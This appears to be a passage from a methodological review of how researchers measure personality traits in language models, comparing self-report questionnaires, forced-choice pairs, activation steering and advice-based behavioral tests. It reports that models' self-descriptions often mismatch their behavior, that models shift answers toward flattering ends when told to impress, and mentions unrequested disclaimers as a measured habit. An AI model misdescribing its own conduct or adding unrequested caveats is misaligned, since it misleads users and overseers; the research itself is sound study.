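| Method | Extraversion (raise / lower) | Conscientiousness (raise / lower) | Neuroticism (raise / lower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 45 | 87 | 21 |
| Persona prompt | 57 / 21 | 86 / 82 | 22 / 13 |
| Single feature | 66 / 40 | 90 / 83 | 44 / 10 |
| Average difference | 30 / 14 | 72 / 76 | 93 / 13 |

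The single feature moved all three traits in the intended direction, along with agreeableness and, very slightly, openness. In the neuroticism condition, the intervention mostly broke the model and only 14% of the answers were valid, even though the 93% for that trait looks like the greatest success in the table. A trait score therefore needs to be reported with the share of valid answers.

The persona prompt also changed the model's advice considerably on extraversion, agreeableness and openness. This seems to conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, but the advice task is closer to the persona because its options were written to show more or less of the trait. A prompt may change whether a model recommends a sociable or a quiet evening without changing how it plays a card game.

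The single-feature method also changed performance on broader social tasks. Raising extraversion, for example, improved expressive skill and perspective-taking but made the model worse at managing details. The study didn't include persona prompts on these tasks or a self-report questionnaire. Its results are good evidence that an internal change can affect behavior, but they can't show whether the same change would also produce consistent self-reports.

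### Items the model has never seen

Researchers can rule out a memorised key by writing new items after a model's training has ended. Contreras wrote 300 items about habits that human questionnaires don't cover, such as adding unrequested disclaimers. Of these, 240 used an agreement scale, and about half of those were reverse-keyed. Answers from 25 models formed five scales with alphas of at least .93 and were almost the same from run to run.

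These consistent self-descriptions predicted little about the models' behavior. Contreras collected the models' replies to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them for the same five qualities. The average correlation between self-reports and ratings was .09. The ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of .55 to .78, so unreliability doesn't explain the low average. Wordiness was a partial exception at .40, though with 25 models even that figure is uncertain. The correlation was −.14 for caution, the quality that people rated most reliably. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded.

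New items therefore rule out only one explanation for a pass. A model can still work out what a new item measures, often even after researchers remove the obvious trait words.

### Choices between equally flattering statements

Another approach is to make the model choose between two statements that sound equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) built thirty such pairs from Big Five items. Each pair combined statements about two traits, and the model indicated on a seven-point scale which one was more accurate. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated how desirable each statement was on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ratings within a pair never differed by more than 0.18.

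Nine models answered as 50 personas with known trait levels, once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. They responded to the same sixty statements in two formats, in matched pairs and one at a time. When the models rated statements one at a time, the instruction to impress shifted every trait in every model toward the flattering end, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant. Only four of the 45 shifts were significant when the statements came in matched pairs.

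The pairs also have no "agree" option, so a model can't pass or fail by agreeing with everything, though it might still favor the left or right side of the scale. Scores from the pairs matched the personas' intended trait levels less closely than scores from ordinary ratings did, but most correlations stayed above .50. This comparison puts the pairs at a disadvantage, because thirty choices provide less information than sixty ratings.

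Pairing statements that are equally desirable helps prevent a model from choosing answers because they sound good, but it does much less to prevent the model from playing a character. If a researcher tells a model to be an extravert, it can choose the extraverted statement whenever one appears, however desirable the alternative is. Okada and colleagues counted it as a success when a model's choices reflected the persona in its prompt. The method would be useful for checking whether a model trained to be agreeable is just giving nicer answers, but it can't show that the model isn't playing an agreeable character.

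### A change that the prompt can cancel

A researcher can also test whether an induced trait persists despite a competing description. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as 406 fictional characters. They used the scores and character descriptions to find directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to each trait, then shifted the activity along those directions.

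To measure the induction's effect on extraversion, the researchers showed the model ten statements and asked it to choose the five that fitted it best. Five statements were extraverted and five were introverted, such as "I don't talk a lot" and "I keep in the background". The model had to leave out half the list, so it couldn't agree with everything. The induction passed this test, because the model switched from introverted to extraverted statements as the researchers strengthened it.

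When the researchers added a description of an extraverted character to the prompt, the effect disappeared. The model chose according to the description even when they pushed it strongly toward introversion. The push toward extraversion is weaker evidence, because the model was already choosing extraverted statements. The researchers also saw little change in open-ended answers, but they checked these only by eye.

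This result limits what passing the check can show, because the push changed the model's self-description only when nothing else in the prompt determined it. The original effect may still be real, since people also behave differently when they have a role to play, and a chat model that ignored its instructions would be hard to use. A similar test would suit trait fine-tuning, where the competing description should ask for the opposite of the trained trait.

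### Situations that name no trait

Behavioral tests are hardest to fake when they don't mention personality. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned questionnaire statements into 2,262 situations in which a user wants advice. Each situation has two possible actions, one that fits the original statement and one that goes against it. The models replied in their own words, and another model identified which action each one had recommended.

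The researchers also reworded the self-report statements to be about advice, so that a model rated, for example, how strongly it recommends seeing things from another person's side. This removes the objection that a chatbot has no social life to report on. The 25 models' self-reports still predicted their advice poorly. Models often endorsed thinking before acting and then recommended the impulsive option. Some of this may be reasonable, since a person can believe in thinking first and still see that a situation calls for quick action. *AgentHabit* (2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their working habits with what they did in everyday tasks and also found only partial agreement.

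Behavioral tests need some of the same precautions as questionnaires. The high-trait action should sometimes be saying yes and sometimes saying no, unlike in the Dark Triad dilemmas. The choice of judge also matters. In Contreras's study, models' self-reports of engagement and adaptability correlated at .53 with ratings by other language models but only .18 with ratings by people. A researcher who used only language models as judges could have concluded that the self-reports were fairly accurate.

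### What a pass and a failure establish

A pass shows that the model can distinguish the two ends of the trait and that its answers depend on the difference, but not why it answers as it does or whether its behavior has changed.

Failing the check discredits the higher score, but the model may still have the trait. It can express the trait in conversation but use the rating scale badly, as one of the systems tested by Cho and colleagues seemed to do.

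What a model needs beyond passing the check depends on what counts as having a trait. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) defends a behavioral standard because the classical definition describes personality as something "inferred from a pattern of behaviors". There is some reason to trust people's questionnaire scores because they predict outcomes such as divorce and career success, but language models' scores have no comparable record of prediction.

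Behavior isn't the only reasonable standard for deciding whether a model has a trait. Psychologists treat what people report about themselves and what others report about them as separate kinds of data, and *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies this distinction to models. Behavior can also hide a tendency. A shy teacher talks all day because the job requires it, and a chatbot's instructions can determine its behavior even more completely. Nor can a single task show whether a model has a trait, since a model may be cautious in a card game and reckless in its advice.

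Describing itself is also something a model does, and it can have consequences. Suppose training makes a model describe itself as cautious across many wordings and separate conversations, without a persona prompt. Users who ask whether they can rely on it will get a different answer than before. If the description stays in the conversation, it may also influence what the model does next, as the same-conversation results suggest. The training has then had a real effect, even if the model takes as many risks as before. A researcher can accurately claim that the model now consistently describes itself as cautious, but would have to test separately whether it acts cautiously.
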